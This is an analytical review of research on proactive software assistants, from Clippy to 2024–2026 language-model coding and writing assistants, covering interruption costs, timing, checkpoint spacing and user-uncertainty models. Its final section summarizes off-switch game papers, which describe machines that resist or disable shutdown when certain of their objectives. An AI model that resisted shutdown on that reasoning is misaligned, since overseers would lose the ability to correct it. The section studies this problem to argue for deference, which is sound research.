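*Be Quiet?* (Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, 2003) tested whether people dislike unrequested suggestions in general or only bad ones. The researchers built a text editor with no menus or mouse, in which every command was a key combination. After watching a video about the commands, 49 Georgia Tech undergraduates made 25 corrections to a document, one per page. Fifteen had a proactive assistant, 18 had a reactive assistant that only answered questions, and 16 had a paper manual.

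Both assistants appeared as a woman's talking head in a corner of the screen, and a hidden experimenter chose what they said. The proactive assistant also gave tips when a student did something the long way or when the next step was obvious. For example, it gave the keys for pasting right after a student had copied some text. It could suggest only five commands, each at most once, and only if the student had not already used the command or asked about it.

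The students took 874 seconds on average with the proactive assistant, 869 with the reactive one and 805 with the manual. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.59), meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time. The groups also remembered similar numbers of commands afterward (12.1, 11.6 and 10.8, respectively).

Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that the three kinds of help were equivalent is too strong. The groups were small and individual times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 213 seconds. The results are therefore compatible with the tips making people about two and a half minutes faster or slower on a task that took less than fifteen minutes.

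The tips don't seem to have replaced questions either. Students with the proactive assistant received help 13.6 times on average, counting both tips and answers. At most five of these were tips, so the students must have asked at least 8.6 questions on average, as many as the reactive group.

The students rated the assistants on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so low numbers mean agreement.

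| Statement | Proactive assistant | Reactive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It was worthwhile | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| It helped with the task | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| I would like to have it | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| It was annoying | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| It was intrusive | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| It was distracting | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| It made suggestions at the right time | 1.7 | Not asked |

Only the difference for "worthwhile" was statistically significant. Because Xiao and colleagues had made many comparisons, they thought it safest to conclude that the two assistants differed little or not at all. They had expected students to find the proactive assistant more annoying and intrusive, but the ratings show no sign of that.

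In interviews, 12 of the 15 students with the proactive assistant liked its unrequested tips. Of the other three, one thought it might get annoying, but one complained that it didn't do enough and another that it had been silent when help was needed. By contrast, only four of the 18 students with the reactive assistant liked the idea of adding such tips. All the students who had used an assistant knew Clippy and had strongly negative opinions of it. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the reactive group was imagining something like Clippy, which seems likely. If so, asking people whether they want unrequested help is a poor way to find out whether they would like it.

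The experiment tested unrequested help under almost ideal conditions. The editor was new to everyone, so nearly any tip was useful, and a person who knew all the commands chose the tips. Nobody received the same tip twice. The results show that a talking face and a few interruptions are not enough to annoy most people, but they don't show which of Clippy's other faults annoyed its users.

### Sorting out the faults

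Clippy's best-known guess was that someone who typed "Dear" and a name was writing a letter. The guess was probably right most of the time, but the mistake was to assume that the person wanted help. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, the Stanford student Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for a thesis on why people hated the paperclip, and he considered the letter offer Clippy's main fault. One Harvard student told the newspaper he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". In Horvitz's expected-utility rule, the relevant probability is the probability that the user wants help, which Lumiere estimated separately. Better guesses would not have fully solved the problem, because even users who wanted help got those complicated screens.

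Irrelevant tips may matter less than one would expect. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) repeated the experiment with 51 students and made half of the unrequested tips irrelevant for one group. This group rated the tips' usefulness at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.6 for a group that received only relevant tips, and did not find the assistant significantly more annoying. When the assistant instead gave wrong answers to half of the students' questions, the rating for its answers fell from 6.4 to 4.6. Students seemed to forgive a bad tip more readily than a bad answer because they did not expect the assistant to know what they were thinking.

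This is some evidence against blaming Clippy's poor guesses alone. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could have missed a drop of up to two points in the usefulness of the tips. The irrelevant tips were also short spoken sentences, which students could ignore and keep typing.

Timing is harder to assess because neither experiment varied it independently. In the 2004 study, even a person watching the screen and following strict rules could not time the tips to suit everyone. Thirty-one students received only tips that the researchers considered relevant, yet nine thought some were irrelevant. Four of the nine said the advice came too late, after they had done the job the long way, and three found it distracting in the middle of a task.

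Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who studied how people treat computers as social partners, emphasized Clippy's failure to learn. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, he describes how Clippy offered help with every letter, no matter how often the user had refused. Lumiere's rule against repeating an offer would have helped only for a while, since the offer could return once the user had moved on. Lumiere's record of the user's skills might have helped more for someone who wrote letters every day.

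Repetition would also explain why people liked the Assistant in tests but disliked it in everyday use. Sinofsky remembers frequent praise from people who tried it before release, and the Georgia Tech students liked their assistant too. A test session is too short for anyone to refuse the same offer many times. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies compared an assistant that remembered refusals with one that did not. The early testers may also have been more polite, or less expert, than the people who later complained.

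Nass blamed Clippy's manners more than its looks. In 1998, Microsoft asked him for evidence that Clippy could be improved, and he wrote a new script for it. If a user said a suggestion had not helped, Clippy expressed anger at Microsoft and opened an email for the user to complain about the help system. Nass reports that the 25 people who saw this version loved it, although the help was no better. He had a theory to promote and tested no comparison group, and users might have tired of the joke quickly. Still, the test suggests that people's feelings about an assistant depend on more than the quality of its help.

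The 2004 experiment supports the same conclusion. Students who had a higher opinion of the assistant's face found it friendlier, and those who had a higher opinion of its voice found it less annoying. Their speed on the task made no clear difference to either rating. Four students said they liked the Office Assistant after replacing the paperclip with another character, such as the cat or the dog. Four others disliked Clippy because its text box required a response and could cover the tools they needed. Lumiere's window was designed not to require a response, and it would not have needed a cartoon character.

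Users also blamed the character for things it had not done, so some complaints about Clippy were really about other parts of Word. Sinofsky's team had the character deliver ordinary messages, such as asking whether to save a file. Swartz found that even fairly experienced users thought the Assistant was responsible for other automatic behavior, such as formatting (thesis quoted in Nova, 2009, *About why people hate Clippy*).

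A minority seem to dislike interruption itself. In the 2004 study, four students who had received only relevant tips still called the assistant's behavior "interfering" or "annoying". One of them objected that the user is supposed to control everything, and would rather not deal with the tips even if they helped in the long run. That is close to Shneiderman's position. Better-chosen tips would not have satisfied this student, but an off switch would have. The Office Assistant had one, though Salon reported that it took some effort to use.

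## When does help that nobody asked for do people good?

Unrequested help tends to go well when it comes at a natural break in the work, is relevant to what the person is doing and is easy to ignore. Experiments with language-model assistants in 2025 and 2026 give fairly good evidence that people like such help, but less evidence that it improves their work. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, found a clear gain, but they compared their assistants with a chat program that could not see the user's work, so part of the gain probably came from the assistants being able to see it.

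### What an interruption costs

An interruption takes time to deal with, and getting back into the original task takes more. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that programmers spend a lot of time rebuilding the context of their work after each interruption. During this "resumption lag" they make more errors and feel more frustrated.

In 2002, Daniel McFarlane compared four ways to interrupt people playing a computer game. The system could interrupt immediately, interrupt on a fixed schedule, wait until it estimated that the player was free, or announce that something was waiting and let the player choose when to deal with it. Players generally did best when they could choose the moment, except when a prompt response mattered most.

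Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey looked for moments when an interruption would do less harm, and found that mental workload falls at the boundaries between subtasks, such as when a writer has finished one paragraph and not yet begun the next. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, use this finding to explain why programmers accept help more readily at some points than others.

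A system that waits for such a boundary may wait too long. Horvitz's answer was bounded deferral, in which the system holds a message until the user is free but delivers it anyway after a set time. Suppose a busy user has a one in four chance of reaching a break in any given minute. With a limit of five minutes, 76% of messages reach the user at a break (1 − 0.75⁵), after an average wait of about three minutes. Doubling the limit raises the share to 94% and the average wait to just under four minutes. The longer limit therefore seems better, except for the few messages that can't wait ten minutes.

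Help with a task usually stops being useful sooner than a message does, so an assistant has less time to wait for a good moment to offer it.

### Whether people got more done

Chen and colleagues gave 65 students Python programming tasks, such as adding features to the code for an online store. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, which answered only when asked, and 20 minutes with one of three "proactive" assistants, which also made suggestions unasked. All the assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

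In the basic proactive version, the assistant showed three one-line suggestions in the chat window when the student had been idle for 5 seconds, at most once every 20 seconds. The student could click on a suggestion to see the details. The assistant made no suggestions while the student was typing, but it offered help immediately if the student's program produced an error. Another version added a button that previewed how a suggestion would change the code. A "persistent" version offered five suggestions at a time, cut the 20-second wait to 5 seconds and left out some of the model's instructions.

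All three versions of the proactive assistant increased the share of tests that the students' code passed. The increase was 18% with the basic version, 12.1% with the version that had previews and 11.6% with the persistent version. On the tasks where students had to build a small system, a third of them wrote their own tests with a proactive assistant, compared with 13% without one. This may have contributed to the gain, since students who test their code find more of their mistakes.

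But the ordinary chat assistant could not see the student's code, which is why one student called it "pretty useless". A fairer comparison would use a chat assistant that can read the code but waits to be asked.

Pu and colleagues had 18 computer science students each do three small Python projects, each with a different assistant. All three assistants used the same GPT-4 model and the same general instructions. One only answered requests. Another also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative, but didn't show where it was working. The third did the same, but with a visible cursor, a bubble that showed what it was doing, and conversations attached to particular lines of code. The students rated all three as similarly aware of their actions.

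The students completed 50 of the 54 projects within the half-hour limit, taking just under 17 minutes on average. The assistants made no significant difference to the time. The 2003 experiment at Georgia Tech had much the same result.

Pu and colleagues did find one way that unrequested help saved time. The students needed about 35 seconds to take in each response from the assistant that waited to be asked, but only 19 or 20 seconds with the two that took the initiative. Kuo and colleagues found a similar gap among professional programmers, who took 45 seconds to respond to code the assistant offered unprompted and 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves.

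Both research teams read this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand, but the content of the help may explain it instead. In Kuo and colleagues' data, examples to learn from made up 42% of the code in conversations that users started and 15% in those that the assistant started. The rest was mostly ready-made changes that the programmer could apply directly, which naturally take less time to deal with. A person who asks a question may also want a longer answer than one who gets an unexpected tip.

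Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, avoided this problem by keeping the help the same. They paid 66 people to play Rush Hour online, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a small grid to let a red car out. A third of the players had no help. Another third could press a button whenever they wanted the computer to make some moves. The rest chose before each puzzle how long they could be idle before the computer stepped in, and how many moves it would make. Any action by the player restarted the timer. In both groups that had help, the moves came from a search algorithm, not a language model, and always followed a shortest solution.

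Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second, plus five cents for each move the computer made. The computer took up to a second per move, so its help cost up to six cents a move. That help was worth buying only if the player would have needed more than about six seconds to find an equally good move.

Players with either kind of help wasted fewer moves but got no further with the puzzles than players without help. The timer group also finished with significantly less money than the unaided group. The button and timer groups did not differ significantly on any measure of performance. This is the cleanest comparison of requested and unrequested help in recent work, although the players had chosen the timer's settings and so had agreed to the help in advance.

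### What people said about it

People can dislike an assistant that improves their results. Chen and colleagues' persistent version raised the share of tests passed about as much as the version with previews did, but only 47% of its users preferred it to the ordinary chat, compared with 80% for the preview version and 90% for the basic version. Users of the persistent version complained that it was distracting. They opened more suggestions per task than users of the basic version (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences could be due to chance.

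Luo and colleagues found hints of the opposite pattern, in which people like the help more without doing any better. The timer group rated the computer's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and the button group at 4.1. This difference was not significant (p = 0.097) until the researchers adjusted for how often each player had received help, or for how far each had got with the puzzles. Having a button or a timer could have affected both, so the adjustment doesn't make the finding much stronger. If the difference is real, one reason may be that players with a timer did not have to keep deciding whether to give in and pay for help.

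In Pu and colleagues' experiment, many students said the assistants that took the initiative made them more efficient, although their completion times did not improve. They also found these assistants more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 4.6 for the assistant that acted invisibly, 3.8 for the one with a visible cursor and 1.6 for the one that waited.

People also had mixed feelings about unrequested help with creative writing. In *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026), 11 engineers wrote short stories with two assistants. One was an ordinary chat, and the other was a chat that also prepared suggestions when the writer had been idle for 20 seconds or pressed a help button. The engineers felt they could express themselves better with the second assistant, and they reported no significant change in workload or in their sense that the story was their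 own. Some still found the second assistant meddlesome. One wanted to be left alone but liked knowing that it was "thinking in the background". The researchers did not report whether the stories were any better.

People can also be satisfied with unrequested help without noticing what they lose by it. In *Is That Clear?*, people whose assistant asked unprompted clarifying questions requested fewer changes afterward, partly because the first answer suited them better. But the questions also changed how people engaged with and relied on the answer, and someone who requests fewer changes may be checking less. The paper therefore recommends that researchers also measure what users stop doing for themselves when a system takes the initiative.

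### The right moment

Pu and colleagues' two proactive assistants intervened 398 times. The students used the help in 53% of cases and ignored or missed it in 35%. In the other 12%, they looked at what the assistant had done, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. How often they used the help depended on what had triggered it.

Kuo and colleagues studied the same question in ordinary work. They added an assistant to a programming tool made by JetBrains, which employs some of the researchers, and 15 professional programmers used it for five days on their own projects. The assistant offered advice on code quality when a programmer committed changes (saved them to the project's permanent record), gave the tool's AI an unclear instruction, or turned down an edit the AI proposed.

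| What triggered the help | Researchers | Share of offers that people took up |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting several lines of code | Pu and colleagues | 73% |
| Writing a comment in the code | Pu and colleagues | 69% |
| Running the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% |
| Committing changes | Kuo and colleagues | 52% |
| Giving the AI an unclear instruction | Kuo and colleagues | 46% |
| Turning down an edit by the AI | Kuo and colleagues | 31% |

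The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Kuo and colleagues counted an offer as taken up if the programmer opened it, while Pu and colleagues looked for a more substantial response, such as replying to the assistant or adapting its code.

Kuo and colleagues concluded that help works best at boundaries in the work and badly in the middle of a task. Their data support only part of this. Offers prompted by an unclear instruction also come in the middle of a task, and programmers opened 46% of them. With only 35 cases, that can't be distinguished from the 52% at boundaries. The poor mid-task result comes from offers made just after programmers had said no to the AI. They dismissed 62% of these, and one compared them to advertising. They seem to have objected more to being offered help again after a refusal, as Clippy used to do, than to the timing.

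Help offered at task boundaries can also come too often. Pu and colleagues' assistants responded whenever a student finished a block of code, often just to acknowledge it and ask whether the student needed anything else. The students ignored about half of these messages. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a helper called PEARL gave advice after every move in a game, and four of the ten players objected to being interrupted. One said that it gave feedback "even though you haven't finished your updates". Several of the same players liked its explanations when they had asked for them.

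Inactivity is harder to interpret. Pu and colleagues' assistants offered help when a student hadn't typed or moved the cursor for 30 seconds, on the theory that the student was stuck or had attention to spare. Students said they were usually thinking, and would rather try to solve the problem before asking for help themselves. But Luo and colleagues found that inactivity did signal a need for help in their puzzles. Players who had a button for requesting help usually pressed it after a pause longer than about 92% of the gaps between their other actions.

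The two findings are compatible because, as with Lumiere, a pause alone is weak evidence that someone wants help. A puzzle that charges a cent a second also discourages players from taking their time to think. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting players set the timer, since players know roughly how long they like to think. Preferences still varied. Of the 12 unaided players who planned their moves systematically, 10 said they would want help only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted it to appear after failed attempts.

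The kind of work also matters. Pu and colleagues reported that students disliked interruptions most while writing new code. Disruptions were not unusually common at that stage, which accounted for a third of all disruptions and 38% of all interactions with the assistants. The result is clearer for debugging, which accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. Someone whose program has just failed usually expects to deal with a problem, and the error message gives the assistant something definite to work on.

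Help can also come before the user knows enough to judge it. The *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants on simulated users, who can accept an offer, reject it or first look for more information. For example, if the assistant offers to schedule a meeting as soon as an email notification appears, the user has to read the email before deciding. LookOut's delay was meant to avoid this kind of problem. The simulated users accepted 72% of offers from the best assistant, which used a Claude model, and rejected 8%. For the other fifth or so, they wanted more information first. However, simulated users don't get annoyed, so these rates are weak evidence of how people would respond.

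### Easy to ignore, but visible

Most of the better-liked assistants showed very little until the user asked for more. Chen and colleagues used one-line summaries, and Yoshida and colleagues used a small dot. An early version of Kuo and colleagues' assistant opened the chat window by itself. The seven programmers who tried it found this intrusive, so the final version showed a small notice and opened the chat only if the user clicked on it.

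An assistant that is easy to ignore may go unused. Huang and Narechania (2026), in *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web*, tested this with WebSeek, a browser extension for collecting information from web pages into tables and charts. Fifteen students used it to check a claim about Olympic medals and to choose a computer monitor. When a student had filled in the first rows of a table, WebSeek proposed the next few in color, inside the table. The student could press Tab to accept them or keep typing to dismiss them. When a student had been idle for five seconds, WebSeek listed larger proposals, such as joining two tables, in a side panel.

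The students rated the proposals inside the table 4.93 out of 5 and used them in 83% of sessions, but they rated the side panel 3.42 and used its proposals in only 14%. Several said checking the panel took too much attention, and one looked at it only when she was about to type a request anyway.

Besides appearing in a different place, the proposals inside the table were smaller and continued something the student had already started. They were also more accurate. In a separate test with a simulated user, at least 98% of them were correct, compared with 80 to 94% of those in the panel. The low usage figure for the panel understates its benefit, because a few students read a suggestion there and then carried it out by hand.

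Many students learned to stop typing and wait for WebSeek to fill in the table, so by then its help was only partly unrequested. They still spent 67% of their time on manual steps, and they rated direct manipulation almost as highly as the proposals in the table. This is close to the coupling of automation and direct manipulation that Horvitz had argued for. All 15 students finished both tasks, and 12 reached the right conclusion about the medals, but without a comparison group it is unclear whether WebSeek's suggestions helped.

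Users need to see what an assistant is doing when it changes their work directly. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the invisible assistant's edits often surprised students. They rated their awareness of its actions at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the assistant with a cursor and 6.6 for the one that waited for requests. Eight of the 18 students said the cursor helped them follow what was going on.

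Pu and colleagues concluded that the assistant's visible presence significantly reduced disruption, but the drop in the disruption rating from 4.6 to 3.8 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Some students also found the cursor itself distracting. Presence may still help, and how much of it people want seems to depend on what the assistant is doing. One student wanted no more than a red underline for a corrected typing error, while students generally expected a clear signal when the assistant rewrote their code. Even a signal as small as the dot in Yoshida and colleagues' study made some writers feel hurried.

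### Relevance, and whose job it is

People reject well-timed help if it is unrelated to what they are trying to achieve. The students in Chen and colleagues' study mostly opened, copied or previewed suggestions without formally accepting or rejecting them. They formally accepted 69, most often ideas for new features and warnings about hidden bugs, and rejected six. Five of those six were about making the code more efficient or better organized. The tests rewarded code that worked, so even sound advice of this kind was of little use to the students.

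Yoshida and colleagues tried to make suggestions more relevant by estimating whether a writer was planning, drafting or revising. In an experiment with ten more engineers, one version of the assistant based its suggestions on the text alone, and the other also used typing speed, deletions and cursor movements. Writers opened 7.4% of the in-text suggestions from the first version and 20.5% of those from the second. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so a larger trial is needed. Even with the second version, writers left about four in five suggestions unopened. That rate of use would be far too low for an assistant that interrupted writers with each suggestion, but these suggestions appeared in the margin, where they were easy to ignore.

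Relevance also depends on which parts of the work people want to keep for themselves. One writer welcomed suggestions about phrasing but felt that unrequested ideas about the story's theme invaded "my territory". Ideas better suited to the story would not have removed this objection, and might have made it stronger.

Students' stated attitudes are consistent with this. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) reports a survey about AI tutors that follow how a student works and step in unasked. Students were more willing to accept such a tutor if they expected it to adapt to their state of learning, and less willing if they expected it to annoy them. Expecting the tutor to adapt predicted willingness more strongly than expecting its help to be useful. The survey measured only willingness, which the 2003 Georgia Tech experiment suggested is a poor guide to how people react to the help itself.

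### Short tasks and small groups

Most of these experiments lasted between 30 and 90 minutes, on tasks the researchers chose. As in the early tests of the Office Assistant, people had little time to get tired of the help. They also had no reason to care about the work afterward. An interruption that makes someone lose track of a half-formed idea does more harm in a project that has taken weeks than in a 20-minute exercise.

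The field study is the best evidence on longer use, but its figures are ambiguous. People actively used Kuo and colleagues' assistant on 18 computers on the first day and on 8 on the fifth. Programmers accepted its offers at a steady rate throughout, which Kuo and colleagues interpreted as a sign of lasting value, but the rate could also have held steady because people who disliked the offers stopped using the assistant. In the final survey, about ten of the 15 respondents said it helped them finish tasks faster, but only four considered its suggestions reliable. To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect any code, so they could not check the assistant's effect on code quality.

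The groups were also too small to settle most of the comparisons. Luo and colleagues planned their sample to detect only a large difference between the button and the timer, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Nearly all the participants in the other experiments were students or engineers, and most were already used to AI tools. Few were beginners, who may need unrequested help most because they don't know what to ask for.

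The models were also older. Pu and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model would probably make fewer irrelevant suggestions and might turn some of the null results into gains, but it might still fail to detect when someone staring at the screen wants to be left to think.

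## Where does the act, ask or wait rule break down?

Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, using one probability and a known set of utilities. Over a long task, small chances of error add up, and a single probability doesn't show whether the program would learn anything lasting by asking a question. A richer calculation can deal with both problems. It can also account for uncertainty about the utilities, which gives the program a reason to defer to the user.

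There are two objections to the rule itself. One is that knowing what someone would probably like is different from having permission to do it. The other is that people often have no definite goal for the system to estimate until they have started work.

### Mistakes that add up

LookOut had only one appointment to draft, but a language-model agent may take dozens of steps to book a trip. If the agent is 98% sure of each step, it clears LookOut's 71% threshold every time and never asks the user. After 35 such steps, the chance of at least one mistake is just over 50% (1 − 0.98³⁵).

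The agent could stop for confirmation after every step, but the checks would then use up much of the time it was supposed to save. Suppose each step takes 60 seconds of work, each check takes the user 30 seconds, and the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step. Nobody notices a mistake until the next check, and the agent then has to redo everything from the mistake onward. On average, that is half the work since the last check. With n steps between checks, the time lost per step is

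30/n + 0.02 × 60 × n/2

The first term is the time spent checking and the second is the expected rework. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2 × 30 / (0.02 × 60)) ≈ 7 steps

| Steps between checks | Checking, seconds per step | Rework, seconds per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 0.6 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
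| 30 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

The exact spacing matters little, since checking every 4 or every 12 steps instead of every 7 adds less than 1.5 seconds of lost time per step. Because of the square root, the best spacing grows slowly as agents improve. An agent with a quarter of the error rate, 0.5% per step, should still stop about every 14 steps.

Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a large computer should save its work in case it crashes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) credits it to a 1974 paper by Young. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) extends it to silent errors, which the machine detects only some time after they happen. An agent's wrong click on a booking page is closer to a silent error than to a crash.

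In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a fuller model for AI agents. They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip. Seven disliked being able to check only at the end. Six said that a button for taking over at any moment still left them unsure when to look, and one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". When something went wrong, people usually scanned the record from the beginning, found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

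The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a probability of success to each step. It then works backward from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time. This is still an expected-utility calculation in which only time counts, so the failure comes from applying Horvitz's rule to each step separately, not from the principle behind it.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The average task took 229 seconds with the model's checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred the extra checks. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but late mistakes took 4.5% longer to deal with than with a single final check.

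The preference is convincing, but the 13.5% figure is only a rough guide. Every run in the comparison contained a mistake. At the assumed accuracy, about a third of runs would have had none, and extra checks can only slow those down. On the other hand, if every step is equally likely to go wrong, the first mistake is more likely to come early in a task, when checks help most. The assumed error rates of 7% to 12.5% per step are also high, and a more reliable agent would gain less from checks.

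The model also assumes that a check reveals any mistake. In the first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Some of these cases were ambiguous, such as one involving a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links.

Time is a poor measure of harm when a step can't be undone. If the agent sends an email at step four, a check after step seven comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might stop before every high-stakes action, however accurate the agent seems. A sensible design would space its routine checks by the square-root rule and apply Horvitz's threshold to each step that is hard to reverse, using the full harm of a mistake to set the threshold.

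### One number for several kinds of doubt

An agent's confidence can be low for more than one reason, as the email about the hockey pool showed. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* that an assistant should identify why it is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. Their main example is a home assistant, and the table applies their distinctions to one deciding whether to close the blinds.

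| Why the assistant is unsure | What it could do |
|---|---|
| It knows what most people like, but not what this user likes | Ask about the user's general preference |
| It knows that the user closes the blinds for screen work, but not whether they are working now | Ask about the present situation |
| A sensor is temporarily unreliable | Wait for another reading |
| The user's choices really do vary from day to day | Stop asking, and choose whatever is easiest to reverse |
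| Two people in the room want different things | Point out the disagreement, or follow a rule the household has agreed |

All five cases could produce the same estimate, say a 60% chance that closing the blinds is right. Suppose the utilities are the same as in the calendar example and asking a question reduces utility by 0.3. A perfect answer would add only 0.28, so a program that counts only today's utility should close the blinds without asking.

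That is correct if the user's choices vary, because today's answer says nothing about tomorrow. But suppose the 60% comes from other households, where six people in ten always want the blinds closed and four never do. A single answer then settles the matter for good, and over the next 20 afternoons it could be worth as much as 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. The program should ask. (The true gain would be smaller, since a user who reopens the blinds also shows the assistant what they want.)

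Expected utility can therefore handle most of these distinctions if the calculation includes later decisions. Telling the cases apart is harder for the assistant. If a user has closed the blinds on three afternoons out of five, the assistant may have too little data, or the user may have no fixed preference. An and colleagues, borrowing from research on machine exploration, suggest that an assistant should keep gathering evidence only while its predictions are improving. That seems reasonable, but they report no experiment, so it is unclear how many unnecessary questions this would prevent.

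Disagreement between two people is a different problem, because even if the assistant knows exactly what each of them wants, more evidence won't settle whose wishes should count for more. An and colleagues would keep each person's preferences separate from the procedure for reconciling them. Somebody still has to choose that procedure, and Horvitz's rule doesn't help with the choice because it has only one user and one set of utilities.

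### Doubt about the utilities

An assistant may correctly estimate that a user wants a tidy inbox without knowing how much they would mind losing a particular email. LookOut's users could change its default utilities, but the rule makes no allowance for errors in the utilities it uses.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether a machine would let a person switch it off if it were trying to maximize that person's utility but was uncertain what that utility was. A machine that is certain of its objective may have a reason to resist, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. In their game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The last choice amounts to asking for confirmation.

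For example, suppose an office assistant is considering whether to cancel a weekly meeting. It puts a 60% chance on this being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance on its being worth −10, perhaps because a junior colleague relies on the meeting for help. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected utility of cancelling is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the assistant instead proposes the cancellation to a user who always judges correctly, the user allows it only when it is good. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting.

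Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that information never has negative expected value, which holds only when obtaining the information does not itself reduce utility. Their game leaves out any utility the person loses by being interrupted. In the meeting example, a loss of 4 would cancel the gain from deferring.

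People also make mistakes. If the user judges correctly with probability r, whether the cancellation is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × r − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − r) = 10r − 4

If the user is right 80% of the time, deferring is worth 4. At 60% it is worth 2, the same as acting, and below that the assistant does better by cancelling the meeting without deferring. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, deferring beats acting only if the user is right more often than the assistant expects to be, so an assistant that is 90% sure gains by deferring only if the user is right more than 90% of the time.

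The user doesn't need to be as accurate when the potential loss is large. If the assistant is 90% sure but a wrong cancellation is worth −50, acting is worth 4. Deferring to a user who is right with probability r is worth 14r − 5, which is more than 4 when r is above about 64%. Asking can therefore make sense even if the user is often wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern of errors, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

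σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how sharply the person becomes more likely to approve as the action's true value rises, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The less certain the machine is, the stronger the case for deferring to the person. If the person's choices hardly depend on the action's value, s is close to zero, and the person overrules the machine mostly at random. In the researchers' example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch.

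A machine that defers still needs well-calibrated uncertainty, so designers can't solve the problem by making every machine extremely unsure of itself. In the researchers' calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more doubt made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalizes the game to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

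*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine can have a reason to avoid the off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. The office assistant may have read a long email thread in which everyone asks to drop the meeting. A user who hasn't seen the thread could sensibly block the cancellation, and the assistant could predict this. The paper also proves that simple ways of giving the user more information can backfire.

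These models repair Horvitz's rule by having the machine learn about the utilities too. The machine consults the person because their decision is informative, so there is less reason to consult them as the machine becomes more confident or the person less reliable. But many people would want the final say over their own meetings even if a program were better at scheduling them.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a different reason for an assistant to defer. The assistant acts under a mandate, a revocable authorization that sets out what it may do for a person. Once the person revokes it, the assistant has no authority to act for them, however useful the action would be. Ferreira works for an AI company and reports no experiments, but the distinction between usefulness and authority doesn't depend on experimental results. As with the limit on unauthorized changes in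 *Proactive Service Agents*, the assistant would compare expected utilities only among the actions it is allowed to take.

### Goals that form along the way

In the off-switch game, the person has some idea of what the action is worth to them, even if they sometimes choose badly. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox PARC, questioned whether people usually know this much. Her colleagues were designing a photocopier help system that would interpret users' actions as steps in a plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argued that we often don't know in advance what outcome we want. We come across one we like, and only then describe it as what we were aiming for all along.

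Suppose the user reads Ana's message and opens the calendar. They see that Thursday is nearly full, remember that most of the budget is already settled, and decide to answer Ana's questions by email. When the message arrived, there may have been no fact about whether they wanted an appointment, even if they might later say they had wanted to avoid a meeting. In that case, LookOut's probability that they wanted one could not have been right or wrong.

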